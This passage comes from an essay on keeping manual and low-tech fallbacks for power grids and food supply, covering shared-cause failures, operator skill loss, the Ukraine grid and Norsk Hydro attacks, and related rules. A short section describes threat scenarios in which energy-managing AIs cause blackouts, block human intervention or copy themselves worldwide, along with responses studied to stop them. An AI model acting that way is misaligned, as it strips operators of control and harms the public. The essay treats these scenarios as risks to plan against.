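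3. Cross-system propagation: other tools reuse the false information, and neighbouring systems come under strain.
4. Control authority: a tired operator, short of time, accepts the assistant's plausible but unsafe recommendation.
5. Response capacity: the operator and the supplier lose time because neither has a plan for an AI incident or knows who is responsible.

A grid company could use this as a checklist, since stopping any one step would limit the damage. The third step matters most for backups but has the least evidence, which Thapa and colleagues say is because such failures are hard to observe and confirm across sectors. They also warn that AI meant to protect equipment could make a disturbance worse if several protective systems react to one another. Germany's solar systems could have made a disturbance worse even without AI.

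### When AI is the threat

An AI system might also cause the catastrophe, by malfunctioning or acting against its operators. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) examines a scenario in which AIs that manage energy cause longer and longer blackouts, and some of the AIs then prevent people from intervening. It models the effect as 5% to 15% of electricity demand in the European Union and the United States going unmet for three months, or about 82 to 246 terawatt-hours. The percentages are assumptions used to estimate the scenario's financial cost, and they don't indicate how likely it is.

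If the same AI also ran the fallback, the fallback would fail because of the event it was built for, even if it had passed every earlier test.

A separate copy of the AI might be better, depending on what caused the failure. A copy with clean data could work well if somebody had fed the main system false data, but every copy would share a fault that came from training. Operators in the middle of a crisis would probably not know which had happened. A model from another company would be a better choice, though given the evidence on correlated errors, operators could not assume that it would fail independently.

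#### The cost of switching it off

Sienicki and Sienicki accept that turning off a dangerous AI often works, but point out that an organisation with the legal authority and physical access to do so can still hesitate because it has no other way to keep an essential service going.

A simple rule shows why a fallback matters here. Let p be the probability that the AI is dangerous, H the harm from leaving a dangerous AI running, and C the cost of switching it off. Switching it off is worthwhile when

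p × H > C

If H is 1,000 and C is 100, operators should act once they think the danger is more than 10% likely. A fallback that cuts C to 10 lowers the threshold to 1%. Early warning signs are usually ambiguous, so a good fallback lets operators act on them instead of waiting for stronger evidence.

The damage would be far greater if an AI had copied itself to computers around the world. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers three extreme responses: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion that can destroy electronics over a huge area), a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools that would fight the rogue one. A Vox article on this research notes that killing such an AI might require killing large parts of the internet. The pulse and the shutdown would also disable many ordinary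 digital backups, so a government could hardly consider either unless its people could get food and water without those backups.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four sessions of RAND exercises in which current and former US officials and policy analysts played the president's security advisers. They first faced a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, then learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried it out. In every session, participants doubted that the country could shut down its networked machines on a large scale, and wanted a way to shut down selected ones. They also wanted backup systems for infrastructure that the AI had compromised beyond repair. One group asked for a means of communication that the AI could not have reached.

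The organisers wrote the AI's global spread into the script, so the exercises are not evidence that it could happen. They do show that experienced people looked for independent backups and found them missing. Participants also noticed that some measures, such as hardening infrastructure and isolating suspect data centres, made sense whether the attacker was China, a terrorist group or an AI. The same is true of independent fallbacks, because people can start using them before anyone knows who the attacker is.

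### Which fallbacks suit which hazards

The table below compares three kinds of fallback. A conventional digital fallback uses computers with fixed rules and no AI. The entries are judgements based on the evidence so far, and a particular system could do better or worse.

| Hazard | AI-managed fallback | Conventional digital fallback | Manual fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war with loss of sunlight | Fails if it needs distant data centres; has no training data from such a disaster | Works where the equipment survives and has power | Works without electricity, but slowly and only with trained people |
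| Severe solar storm | Works if it runs on site with its own power; otherwise may stop with the grid | Works if it has its own power and clock | Works while crews and supplies last |
| AI-enabled attack | Exposed through its model, data and software | Exposed if it is online or shares software or passwords with the main system | Out of remote reach, but attackers can mislead the people running it |
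| AI acting against its operators | Fails if the same AI runs it, and perhaps if a copy does | Works if the AI has no route to it | Works, but the AI can mislead people |

Disconnecting a fallback from networks helps in every row, and removing the AI helps most in the last row. A government could reasonably keep an AI-managed fallback that runs on site with its own power if it were worried only about solar storms, but not if it were worried about AI.

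The manual column looks best because the table doesn't include capacity. People working by hand can restart a pump or deliver flour, but they cannot run a modern grid at its normal output or supply every supermarket. So a manual fallback might provide the least of all the fallbacks, even if it is the most likely to work.

#### What carries over from nuclear winter

Preparations for nuclear winter address the loss of sunlight and the loss of industry, but only the loss of industry is likely in an AI catastrophe. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) evaluates foods that people can produce without much sun as a response to nuclear winter and other agricultural disasters. These foods would be of limited use while ordinary crops could still grow, and some of them need working factories, which an AI-enabled attack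 might stop.

Preparations for the loss of industry carry over much better to outages caused by attackers or AI. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) proposes shortwave radios that stay unplugged until people need them, hand tools for farming, wood-burning stoves, and instructions for making water safe and turning cars into animal-drawn carts. None of these depends on why the power went off. Food stocks would also help, but the world has only a few months' supply, and Denkenberger and colleagues consider storing enough for years too expensive.

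Unlike smoke from a nuclear war, a human attacker or a hostile AI might try to defeat the relief plan. For example, it could broadcast false instructions in a familiar voice to send people away from the food. A radio network meant for AI catastrophes therefore needs a way to prove that a message is genuine. Printed code lists would be safer for this than digital signatures, because the December 2026 announcement has put some current cryptography in doubt.

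### What preparing for the loss of industry is worth

Denkenberger and colleagues estimate that such preparations would cost about $30 million to $50 million. This includes $5 million for a radio network with ten large transmitting stations and 4,000 receivers, which would let 80% of the world's people reach a receiver within a day without motor vehicles. Protecting electricity grids worldwide against solar storms and electromagnetic pulses would cost roughly $100 billion. Protecting the grids would be better, as Denkenberger and colleagues accept, but governments may never pay for it.

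Two models estimate the benefit. The first relies largely on Denkenberger's own estimates and on a poll at a 2018 conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Sandberg supplied the inputs for the second.

| Average estimate for a worldwide loss of industry | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it happens in a given year | 0.3% | 0.09% |
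| Share of humanity's long-term potential lost if it does | 16% | 7% |
| Share of that loss that preparation would prevent | 40% | 3% |

Multiplying the three figures gives a rough value for each year of being prepared, about 0.02% of humanity's long-term potential in the first model and 0.0002% in the second. Most of this hundredfold difference comes from the last row, on how well the preparations would work. Researchers could narrow the gap by testing whether untrained people can build the tools from the instructions.

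The paper compares these preparations with research on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task a person can. It assumes that AGI safety already receives $3 billion. Both models give about 99% confidence that the next dollar would do more good if spent on preparing for the loss of industry. For the last dollar of the programme, confidence falls to 88% in the first model and 50% in the second. The first dollars look so valuable mainly because less than $100,000 had been spent on these preparations. Denkenberger and colleagues say in a preprint of the paper that AGI safety is more important overall and should get more money in total.

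These numbers deserve little weight as predictions. Denkenberger belongs to ALLFED, an organisation that develops such plans, and the researchers knew of no published estimate of the probability of a coordinated cyberattack. AI has changed so much since 2021 that the comparison with AGI safety is out of date. However, the second model uses fairly pessimistic estimates of whether the preparations would work, and its results still support starting them.

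An early draft, *AGI safety and losing electricity/industry resilience cost-effectiveness*, lists a "narrow AI computer virus" among the possible causes of a collapse. Denkenberger and colleagues also mention that people might cut off the world's electricity to stop a rogue AGI. Their yearly probabilities do not appear to include that case. If it is a serious possibility, the preparations are worth more than modeled, because they would make such a shutdown survivable.

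### An outage is not necessarily permanent

Sienicki and Sienicki insist that even a very wide outage is not by itself a permanent catastrophe. People live in many places and circumstances, and some would adapt. A society that has not recovered after ten years may still recover later. Anyone who claims that an AI-caused outage would end civilisation has to explain why survival, repair and rebuilding would all fail. In the energy scenario from *The Loss of Control Playbook*, 85% to 95% of electricity demand would still be met. The shortfall would cause a terrible few months but would not come close to ending industry.

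Denkenberger and colleagues accept part of this. They think losing industry is unlikely to cause human extinction directly, but they worry that cities and cooperation between distant places might collapse and never return, because people have used up the easily reached fossil fuels, the future climate may be less stable, or technical knowledge could disappear. Any of these might prevent recovery, but there is little evidence that any would.

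Low-tech fallbacks are well justified even without the risk of extinction, so they should not be presented mainly as protection against it. If an outage stopped modern farming and transport, stored food would run out within months, and a great many people could die long before anyone knew whether the damage was permanent. The chance of recovery also depends partly on the fallbacks, so a country that lets them disappear because it expects to recover from any outage makes recovery less likely.

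## Whether people can still take over

A manual fallback works only if somebody knows how to operate it. The fourth premise of the argument for low-tech fallbacks is that people lose this ability once software does their routine work. If so, an emergency plan that ends with "switch to manual" may depend on a task that nobody on shift has ever done.

### What automation leaves to people

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants, is the classic source for this worry. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to people, which usually means watching for faults and taking over when the automation fails. Bainbridge argues that automation makes people worse at both.

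Manual skills fade without use. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new setting with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to keep correcting. An expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a novice. Knowledge fades too, because people remember what they use often. They learn how a plant behaves mainly by controlling it and seeing what happens.

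People who take over suddenly also lack a feel for what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge mentions that operators of manually run plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel. They cannot make up for this by watching closely all day, because even motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens.

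An emergency usually means something is wrong with the plant itself, so whoever takes over needs more skill than on a normal day. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people rarely have to step in.

Bainbridge also worried that the first automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. A drill held soon after a company adopts AI could therefore go well but reveal little about how the same drill would go ten years later. Bainbridge draws on earlier experiments but does not measure how quickly these skills disappear.

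### How lost skill becomes a shared cause

If one power company's staff forget how to run their network by hand, a neighbouring company can lend them people who remember. This doesn't work if all the neighbours automated the same task at about the same time and let the same generation of operators retire. The lost skill is then a shared cause of failure, and it may go unnoticed until an event disables the automation at all the companies at once.

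Buying AI from different suppliers does not prevent organisations from losing the same human skill. Two dispatch centres might use AI translation from rival companies, with different models and servers. If both have let their interpreters go, neither can lend the other an interpreter.

### Ukraine, December 2015

The best-known manual recovery followed an attack on three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre (E-ISAC) and the security training institute SANS, describes the attack as the first publicly acknowledged cyberattack to cause power cuts.

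The attackers began by emailing Word and Excel files to employees. When employees opened the files and clicked to enable their content, this installed malware called BlackEnergy. Over at least six months the attackers collected passwords, explored the networks and found a way from the office computers to the control systems. The remote connection between the two apparently required only a password.

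At about 3:30 p.m. on 23 December 2015, power grid operators in Ukraine saw their cursors move across the screen and open circuit breakers, the switches that connect and disconnect power lines. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) describes how the attackers changed passwords so that the operators could not log back in. About 225,000 customers lost power. The three power companies attacked used three different control systems, but this did not protect them, because the attackers operated each system through its own controls.

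The attackers also tried to slow the recovery. They loaded corrupted software onto the devices that carry commands to the substations, so that operators could not have closed the breakers even from a repaired control room. They wiped computers and flooded at least one company's call centre with thousands of calls. They also scheduled the backup power supply for some of the companies' own equipment to switch off.

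Crews drove to the substations, switched the equipment from automatic to manual and closed the breakers by hand. According to SANS, service was back everywhere within three to six hours. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) reports that more than 50 substations were affected. E-ISAC and SANS had counted at least 27, but thought the true number was probably higher.

This recovery needed equipment that people could work by hand and crews who knew where to go and what to do there. E&E News reports that the substations still had manual controls from Soviet times. The attackers had opened the breakers without destroying them and had struck only local distribution, so crews could reconnect customers to a high-voltage network that was still running. Restarting a national grid that had shut down completely would have been much harder. The weather was also unusually mild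 for December.

The number of crews matters as well. A rough estimate is

hours to restore ≈ number of sites × hours per site ÷ number of crews

If each visit takes an hour including the drive, ten crews can restore 50 substations in five hours, but they would need 50 hours for 500. A US official quoted by E&E News said manual control is easier in one small region than across several states. SANS warned at the time that utilities more reliant on automation might not be able to restore large areas this way.

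More than two months after the power came back, the companies still could not operate the breakers remotely, according to Idaho National Laboratory. A company whose staff work 40 hours a week would need 210 people just to keep one person on duty around the clock at each of 50 substations.

### Norsk Hydro, March 2019

Automation had already eliminated some of the skills the aluminium company Norsk Hydro needed when ransomware locked files on thousands of its computers on 19 March 2019. The attack affected all 35,000 employees, and some of the company's 170 plants stopped while others switched to manual work, according to *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency* (Briggs, 2019), an article published by Microsoft, which helped with the recovery.

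Most of Hydro's factories could keep going at first because their machines did not depend directly on the company's office network. But staff had lost the customer lists and order books, and searched waste-paper baskets for printouts. Hydro managers gave this account in interviews for the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons*. A plant in Lichtervelde, Belgium, was barely affected because its sales manager distrusted the computers and printed all the orders every Monday.

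The managers also describe machines so automated that no current employee had ever run them by hand. Retired workers came back to run them. Halvor Molland, Hydro's head of communications, did not go as far as headlines saying pensioners had saved the company, but he thinks Hydro had removed "a few too many buttons" and should put some manual controls back. This is good evidence that an industrial workforce can lose a skill completely, although the cause was ordinary automation, not AI. Former staff can hide the loss only for a while, because twenty years after a plant automates, few of the people who once ran it by hand will be fit to return.

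Claims Journal (2019) reported on 5 April, 17 days after the attack, that most of Hydro's production was at or near normal levels. Restoring the computers took longer, and Molland says that most of the group had to work for six to eight weeks as if it had none. Hydro estimates the total cost at about 800 million kroner (roughly $90 million at the time), most of it in the division that makes shaped aluminium products.

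In Ukraine and at Hydro, people restored basic output long before their computers worked again. An organisation that plans for manual operation should therefore expect to sustain it for weeks. Hydro makes aluminium, so late deliveries were unlikely to endanger its customers' lives.

### Measured evidence of lost skill

The clearest measurement of skill loss under AI comes from medicine. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* covered experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients during the three months before it was introduced and in 22.4% during the three months after.

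The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. Still, it is worrying that experienced doctors might get worse so quickly. The result applies best to infrastructure jobs that involve a similar visual search, such as checking drone pictures of power lines for overgrown trees, and is weaker evidence about tasks such as closing a breaker.

An aviation experiment published in 2014 suggests that different skills fade at different speeds. Sixteen airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks that were usually automated, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. If grid staff are similar, field crews might remember how to close a breaker while control room operators struggle to work out which one to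 close first. This is an analogy from pilots, who have to pass regular simulator checks that many infrastructure workers do not.

People may also never learn a skill, which was Bainbridge's concern about later generations. In a randomised trial published by Anthropic in January 2026, 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar programming tool. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50% on a test afterwards, and those without one averaged 67%. The trial covered a single short session, so it cannot show what years of assisted work would do to a trainee in a control room.

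There is much less evidence from the grid itself. Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026), in *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools in power grid operations*, gave a questionnaire to Nordic grid operators and received 15 responses. The operators considered automation essential because an increasingly volatile power system needs more active balancing, but they were concerned about its reliability, about stress and about the skills they would need. Fifteen people are too few to represent the profession, and the questionnaire measured their attitudes rather than their ability.

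No one seems to have published a measurement of how AI has changed the manual skills of grid operators, grocery planners or emergency call takers. A utility could produce one cheaply by timing its staff on a set of simulated faults before it introduces an AI tool, repeating the exercise every year with the tool switched off, and reporting the results for new recruits separately.

### A 72-hour test

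One five-part proposal, worked out in most detail for chemical plants, would require institutions to prove they can run for 72 hours without AI, under stress and with their current staff.

1. **Triggers.** The plant writes down when staff must switch the AI off or limit it to giving advice. Examples are corrupted sensor data, controls that swing back and forth after the AI changes them, and an operator's judgement that the AI's advice does not match what the instruments show.

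2. **Authority to switch off.** The operator at the console can act without asking anyone. The shift supervisor decides how long the AI stays off and whether to shut the plant down. Security staff investigate but cannot veto an urgent safety decision.

3. **Time to stable manual control.** The plant sets a target, such as 30 minutes, and measures whether staff meet it.

4. **Drills.** Managers watch staff run the plant without AI, and record the error rate and the share of staff who have taken part.

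5. **Staged return.** Engineers find the cause of the failure and check the model and its data. The AI then gives advice only, while people keep control and compare its suggestions with their own decisions.

The proposal illustrates this with a hypothetical exercise at a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points. Participants expect to stabilise the column within 15 to 30 minutes but find that it could take considerably longer. One junior operator has never run the column without the AI and has seen it done only in training slides. The exercise suggests what a drill should look for, but it is not evidence of how real plants would perform.

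Seventy-two hours is a reasonable first test, but it is short compared with the two months in Ukraine or the six to eight weeks at Hydro. A team can get through three days by working overtime. After that, it needs relief shifts staffed by people with the same skills.

If a company runs its drills one site at a time, staff can phone a colleague elsewhere who remembers the old method, and every site may pass even though the whole company depends on the same three people. For a catastrophe fallback, it would be better to test the main and reserve control centres together and forbid calls to suppliers and retired staff.

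Switching off all of the AI may also be difficult. According to CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), some modern local controllers already run small predictive models, for example to balance loads or detect anomalies. Crews might use these controllers once the central system is down. A company that has not listed which controllers run such models could leave some AI on during a drill meant to run without it.

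Full drills are expensive and carry some risk for customers. As a gentler method, Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible. Practice on real equipment would maintain their skills between full drills, but it does not prepare them for unforeseen faults.

### What the rules require

The EU AI Act comes closest to a legal duty to ensure that people can take over. It classes AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. AI that evaluates emergency calls or sets priorities for sending ambulances, fire engines and police is also high-risk. People must be able to oversee these systems and intervene or stop them. Sharma and Pursiainen explain that those people need the necessary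 competence, training and authority.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

Being able to stop an AI does not mean being able to manage without it. The Act refers to bringing a system to a halt in a safe state. Shutting down may well be safe for a chemical plant, but for an electricity grid it is an emergency. An operator could satisfy the oversight duty with a well-trained supervisor and a stop button, and still have nobody who could keep the power supply running afterwards. The Act's infrastructure category also leaves out food distribution, and a tool that only forecasts electricity demand may not count as a safety component.

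Montana came close to requiring that people be able to take over critical infrastructure from AI. The Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) began as a bill "requiring shutdown capabilities" for AI-controlled critical infrastructure. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* quotes a requirement that legislators later removed, to be able to disable the AI's control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". Even that wording would have left "reasonable" undefined and required no drills.

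The law that passed is much weaker. Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) requires whoever deploys the AI to write a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognised framework, but allows them to write it after the system is running. A plan prepared under federal requirements is enough to comply.

In joint guidance from December 2025, CISA and agencies in Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom warn that operators who rely too heavily on AI may lose the ability to run equipment safely by hand, and may not notice a safety problem that the AI has missed. They also advise companies to include AI in their incident response plans. The advice is sound, but companies are not required to follow it.

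Neither the EU Act nor the Montana law requires operators to show that they can keep a service running without AI. A regulator could add this requirement without banning any use of AI, by asking operators for the date and result of their last drill.

### Grids that are too fast to run by hand

Critics object that manual operation suits an older kind of grid. Operators can telephone instructions to a few dozen large power stations, but a modern grid may have hundreds of thousands of solar roofs, batteries and wind turbines, which are too many to telephone and whose output changes by the minute. Some reactions must also happen within milliseconds, and Sharma and Pursiainen give this as a reason to leave them fully automatic. IEEE Spectrum's *Unplugging From Digital Controls to Safeguard Power Grids* attributes Ukraine's quick recovery to a grid with relatively little digital automation, so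 countries with more automated grids may be unable to recover the same way. One security specialist quoted by E&E News called pursuing a manual mode at the expense of cyberdefences "a step backward".

As Bainbridge agreed, people cannot work out what is happening in time when a fault develops within seconds, so the response must be automatic and reliable. But it need not involve AI, because protective relays with fixed settings can keep disconnecting damaged lines while people make the slower decisions. Sharma and Pursiainen likewise want people to approve each step in restoring service and to take command in a crisis.

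Complexity is the harder problem. The best reply is that a fallback does not have to deliver normal service. Suppose a region normally uses 1,000 megawatts, and staff can run a few power stations by hand that supply 300. Hospitals, water pumps and other essential services take 100. The remaining 200 would meet about 22% of everyone else's demand, so engineers could rotate power between neighbourhoods, giving each a little over five hours a day. People would hate this, but they could still charge a phone, pump water and keep a freezer cold.

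American utilities are planning for something similar. Kauffman's *The 'MacGyver Project'* describes "Supplemental Operating Strategies" for running the grid without its digital systems, which depend on keeping physical hand controls in place. E-ISAC and SANS recommend that utilities learn to operate in separate islands, each small enough to recover in a reasonable time. Small generators complicate this because rooftop solar panels keep feeding in power even when it isn't needed. Crews might have to disconnect whole streets on a sunny afternoon to keep an island stable, and they would need to practise that before relying on it.

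The same reasoning applies to food. A shop manager who spent 30 seconds on each of 20,000 products would need 167 hours to place one order by hand. Ordering only 200 staples would take an hour and 40 minutes. The manager would still need a printed list of products and suppliers, and a warehouse that could fill the order without its own software.

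## What AI adds to resilience, and when the gain outweighs the shared risk

Supporters of AI in infrastructure might reply that planning should start with fast automatic recovery rather than manual operation. If software restores power within seconds, most customers never need a crew with a paper map. The argument for low-tech fallbacks allows for this, because AI can lower Q, the chance that a system fails, enough to offset a higher β, the share of its failures that come from causes it shares with its backup. The best measurements of such gains come from power grids, though much of the improvement is due to automation that predates today's AI.

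### Restoring power in seconds

EPB, the electric utility in Chattanooga, Tennessee, had 1,200 automatic switches working on 171 circuits by the spring of 2012. When a line fails, the switches cut off the damaged section and reconnect everyone else, which routinely takes one or two seconds, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ICE Calculator Case Study Overview* (2015). Customers on the damaged section have to wait for a crew.

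| Average per customer in Chattanooga | 2010, before the switches | 2015, after |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes without power in a year | 112 | 61.8 |
| Interruptions in a year | 1.42 | 0.69 |
| Minutes per interruption | 78.9 | 89.6 |

The remaining interruptions are longer on average because the switches deal best with the short, simple ones. The equipment costs about $5.6 million a year and saves customers an estimated $26.8 million, although homes account for only $0.6 million of the savings. Outage minutes fell by 45%, which is a large drop, although a comparison of two years cannot rule out other causes, such as different weather.

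These figures leave out severe storms, so Oak Ridge separately studied one from July 2012. About 41,000 customers got their power back within five minutes. Oak Ridge estimates that they would otherwise have waited 16.8 hours, because ten crews would have had to spend three hours on each of 56 circuits. But that is how long the crews would need to finish every circuit. If each crew worked on one circuit at a time, the average wait would be nearer ten hours.

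Duke Energy Florida reports that similar "self-healing" technology spared its customers about 280,000 extended outages in 2025, and more than 5 million hours without power during three hurricanes in 2024. These estimates come from a press release that gives no method. If they are roughly right, automation also helps in large emergencies, which counts against any blanket rule that digital systems should be used only in normal conditions.

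Neither utility attributes these savings to AI, and switches can do all of this with fixed rules. AI might do better by locating faults from sensor readings, or by planning repairs when many lines fail at once. An evaluation of such tools should compare them with a grid that already has automatic switches, since a comparison with an old manual grid would credit AI with gains that utilities can get without it.

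### Better warning of storms

In weather forecasting, the gain does come from AI. During the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season, five-day forecasts from Google DeepMind's model misplaced storms by an average of about 165 nautical miles (305 km), compared with about 360 for the main American physics-based model, according to heise online's *AI beats meteorologists*. The American model had an unusually bad year, which widened the gap, but DeepMind's model also beat the human forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center.

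One season is a small sample, and Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, count only 13 tropical storms and 5 hurricanes in the Atlantic that year. But by early September 2026 the model was again ahead of the official track forecasts in both the Atlantic and the Pacific, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). The forecasters still make the official forecasts. In an interview published by the National Weather Service, the center's science officer, Wallace Hogsett, says they test AI models before using them as guidance.

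A better forecast helps people only if somebody acts on it. Before a big storm, utilities borrow repair crews from other regions, which can cost a large utility tens of millions of dollars a day. A utility that asks early gets more crews but has to place them using a less accurate forecast. *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment* (Golkar, Alves de Oliveira and Alipour, 2026) used two AI weather models to predict power cuts in 2,491 American counties. It tested a hypothetical plan that sent crews to the counties with the highest predicted risk, then checked how much of the real disruption had happened in those counties.

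Crew placement was clearly worse with forecasts made five days ahead than with forecasts made three days ahead, and waiting longer brought less consistent gains. Sending all the crews early also helped more than sending fewer crews late. These results give a utility a practical reason to act about three days before a storm. They do not measure how much AI improves on older forecasts, and more accurate forecasts did not always lead to better decisions. When Golkar and colleagues added data on soil and vegetation, predictions one day ahead improved by 17.5%, but crew placement did not improve significantly.

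### Attacks, software flaws and scarce supplies

Supporters also expect AI to detect attacks earlier. A program that learns normal activity could flag an account that logs in to 30 wind farms in one night, which staff watching a single site would miss. Security software blocked the attack on the larger Polish heat plant in December 2025, but one blocked attack is not enough to measure how much AI adds to older detection methods.

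Defenders can also use AI to find and fix software flaws. The gain is greatest for office computers and cloud services, which operators can update quickly, and smallest for old controllers in substations.

In a crisis, people also have to divide scarce crews, lorries or flour among many places. Suppose a region has 40 lorries for 200 shops, and floods have closed half of the roads. Planners have used mathematical optimisation on such problems for decades, but those programs need tidy data. AI could read drivers' messages and photographs of damaged bridges, list the roads that are still open and revise the delivery plan every hour. It is reasonable to hope that this might save many lives in a food shortage, but there is not yet a measured gain comparable to Chattanooga's.

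### Who pays when an operator refuses AI

The strongest moral argument for AI is that refusing it also harms people. Small emergencies happen every day, such as a home oxygen machine stopping in a power cut or a dispatcher failing to recognise a cardiac arrest. Nobody investigates the thousands of short outages that software would have prevented, although a blackout caused by software will lead to an inquiry.

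Chattanooga's figures show how much this argument can justify. Its customers gained about 50 minutes of power each per year. A two-week blackout would cost each of them 20,160 minutes. Suppose automation made such a blackout more likely. Counting only minutes, the gain would disappear if the extra probability exceeded

50.2 ÷ 20,160 ≈ 0.25% a year

If every minute without power counted equally, one additional two-week blackout every 400 years would cancel the everyday gain. But a minute in the second week of a blackout is surely worse than a minute on an ordinary evening, because batteries, medicines and fuel have run out by then. If a minute of the long blackout is ten times worse on average, one additional blackout every 4,000 years would be enough. The two weeks and the factor of ten are invented, but with any plausible values, a very small increase in a rare risk could cancel an everyday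 gain that is real and easy to measure.

An operator who argues that refusing AI harms people should first show that the tool in question helps in everyday use. In the Copenhagen trial of AI alerts for cardiac arrest, dispatchers recognised about 93% of confirmed cases with the alerts and 91% without them. A true improvement of two percentage points would be well worth having in a large city, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

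### Right once, or right every time

An emergency service needs a tool that works on every call. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, Google DeepMind, November 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 sets of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try.

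The researchers then applied a stricter standard, under which a model passed a set only if it solved all four variants correctly across repeated attempts (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). The same five models averaged 86%. All five had the ability, since they scored 100% when one success over several tries was enough.

Part of this drop occurs because random errors add up over repeated questions. If a model has a 97% chance of answering each question correctly and its errors are random, it will answer four in a row correctly only 89% of the time. Likewise, an AI agent that gets each step right 97% of the time is more likely than not to make a mistake in a 23-step task. Wilden reports that inconsistent outputs are one reason utilities don't use AI more widely.

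The test probably makes the models look less reliable than they are on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five somewhat older models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Errors in reading images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The result is therefore much stronger evidence of unreliability in AI that inspects photographs of storm damage than in a program that forecasts electricity demand from numbers.

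Intermittent errors are less dangerous for backups than consistent ones. If a model misreads an address on one try in 30, a second reading will usually catch the mistake. Such errors raise Q but have little effect on β. If a model misreads the same address every time, a backup with the same model will misread it too.

### The break-even point

The beta-factor model shows how a more reliable system can leave people less safe. The inputs here are illustrative because nobody has measured β for a real pair of AI systems.

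Before AI, suppose that the main system and its backup each fail one time in a hundred, so Q is 0.01, and that 1% of those failures have shared causes, so β is 0.01. The chance that both fail is

0.01 × 0.01 + (0.99 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.000198

or about 2 in 10,000. Now suppose that AI enters both systems. It halves Q to 0.005, but because both systems use similar models, β rises to 0.10. The chance that both fail becomes

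0.10 × 0.005 + (0.90 × 0.005)² ≈ 0.000520

or about 5.2 in 10,000. Each system is twice as reliable as before, and people lose both of them more than two and a half times as often.

| Situation | Q | β | Both fail, per 10,000 occasions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.0 |
| AI, with no rise in β | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.7 |
| AI, at the break-even point | 0.005 | 0.035 | 2.0 |
| AI, with many shared causes | 0.005 | 0.10 | 5.2 |
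| Much better AI, with many shared causes | 0.002 | 0.10 | 2.0 |

If AI halves Q, joint failures become more common than before once β exceeds about 3.5%. If β reaches 10%, AI has to cut each system's failures by about four fifths to keep the old level of protection.

The break-even point depends on the proportion of failures the two systems already share. If they share 10%, perhaps because they stand in the same basement, halving Q is worthwhile until β reaches about 21%. Adding AI is therefore riskier for a carefully separated pair than for a badly separated one.

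A main system failure can harm people even when the backup works. Hospitals, for example, still postpone operations. In the example with many shared causes, AI prevents about 53 of these lesser failures in every 10,000 occasions and adds about 3 joint failures. AI therefore does more good than harm unless a joint failure is more than about 17 times as bad as a failure that the backup covers.

For a supermarket's ordering system on a normal day, a joint failure might well be less than 17 times as bad, because shoppers can go elsewhere or eat food they have at home. For power and food during a catastrophe, it could be thousands of times as bad. The same AI product can therefore be a sensible purchase for daily operations but a poor one for a catastrophe backup, even if everyone agrees on how well it works.

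### Why everyday records cannot settle the dispute

Adopting AI and watching the results might not settle this, because a trial could reveal the gain without revealing the added shared risk. Suppose that each system in the example faces 100 occasions a year on which it could fail. With AI, the main system fails once every two years instead of once a year, and a careful manager would probably notice that within a decade or so. Joint failures rise from one in about 50 years to one in about 19, but the most likely number in a ten-year trial is zero in either case.

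The usual statistics make the problem worse by leaving out the worst days. Chattanooga's annual figures exclude severe storms. Duke Energy Florida's average of 64 minutes without power in 2025, its lowest in more than two decades, excludes named storms. Utilities have good reason to exclude storms, because one hurricane would hide any trend in routine maintenance. But someone who wants to know how a fallback performs in a hurricane needs data from the excluded days.

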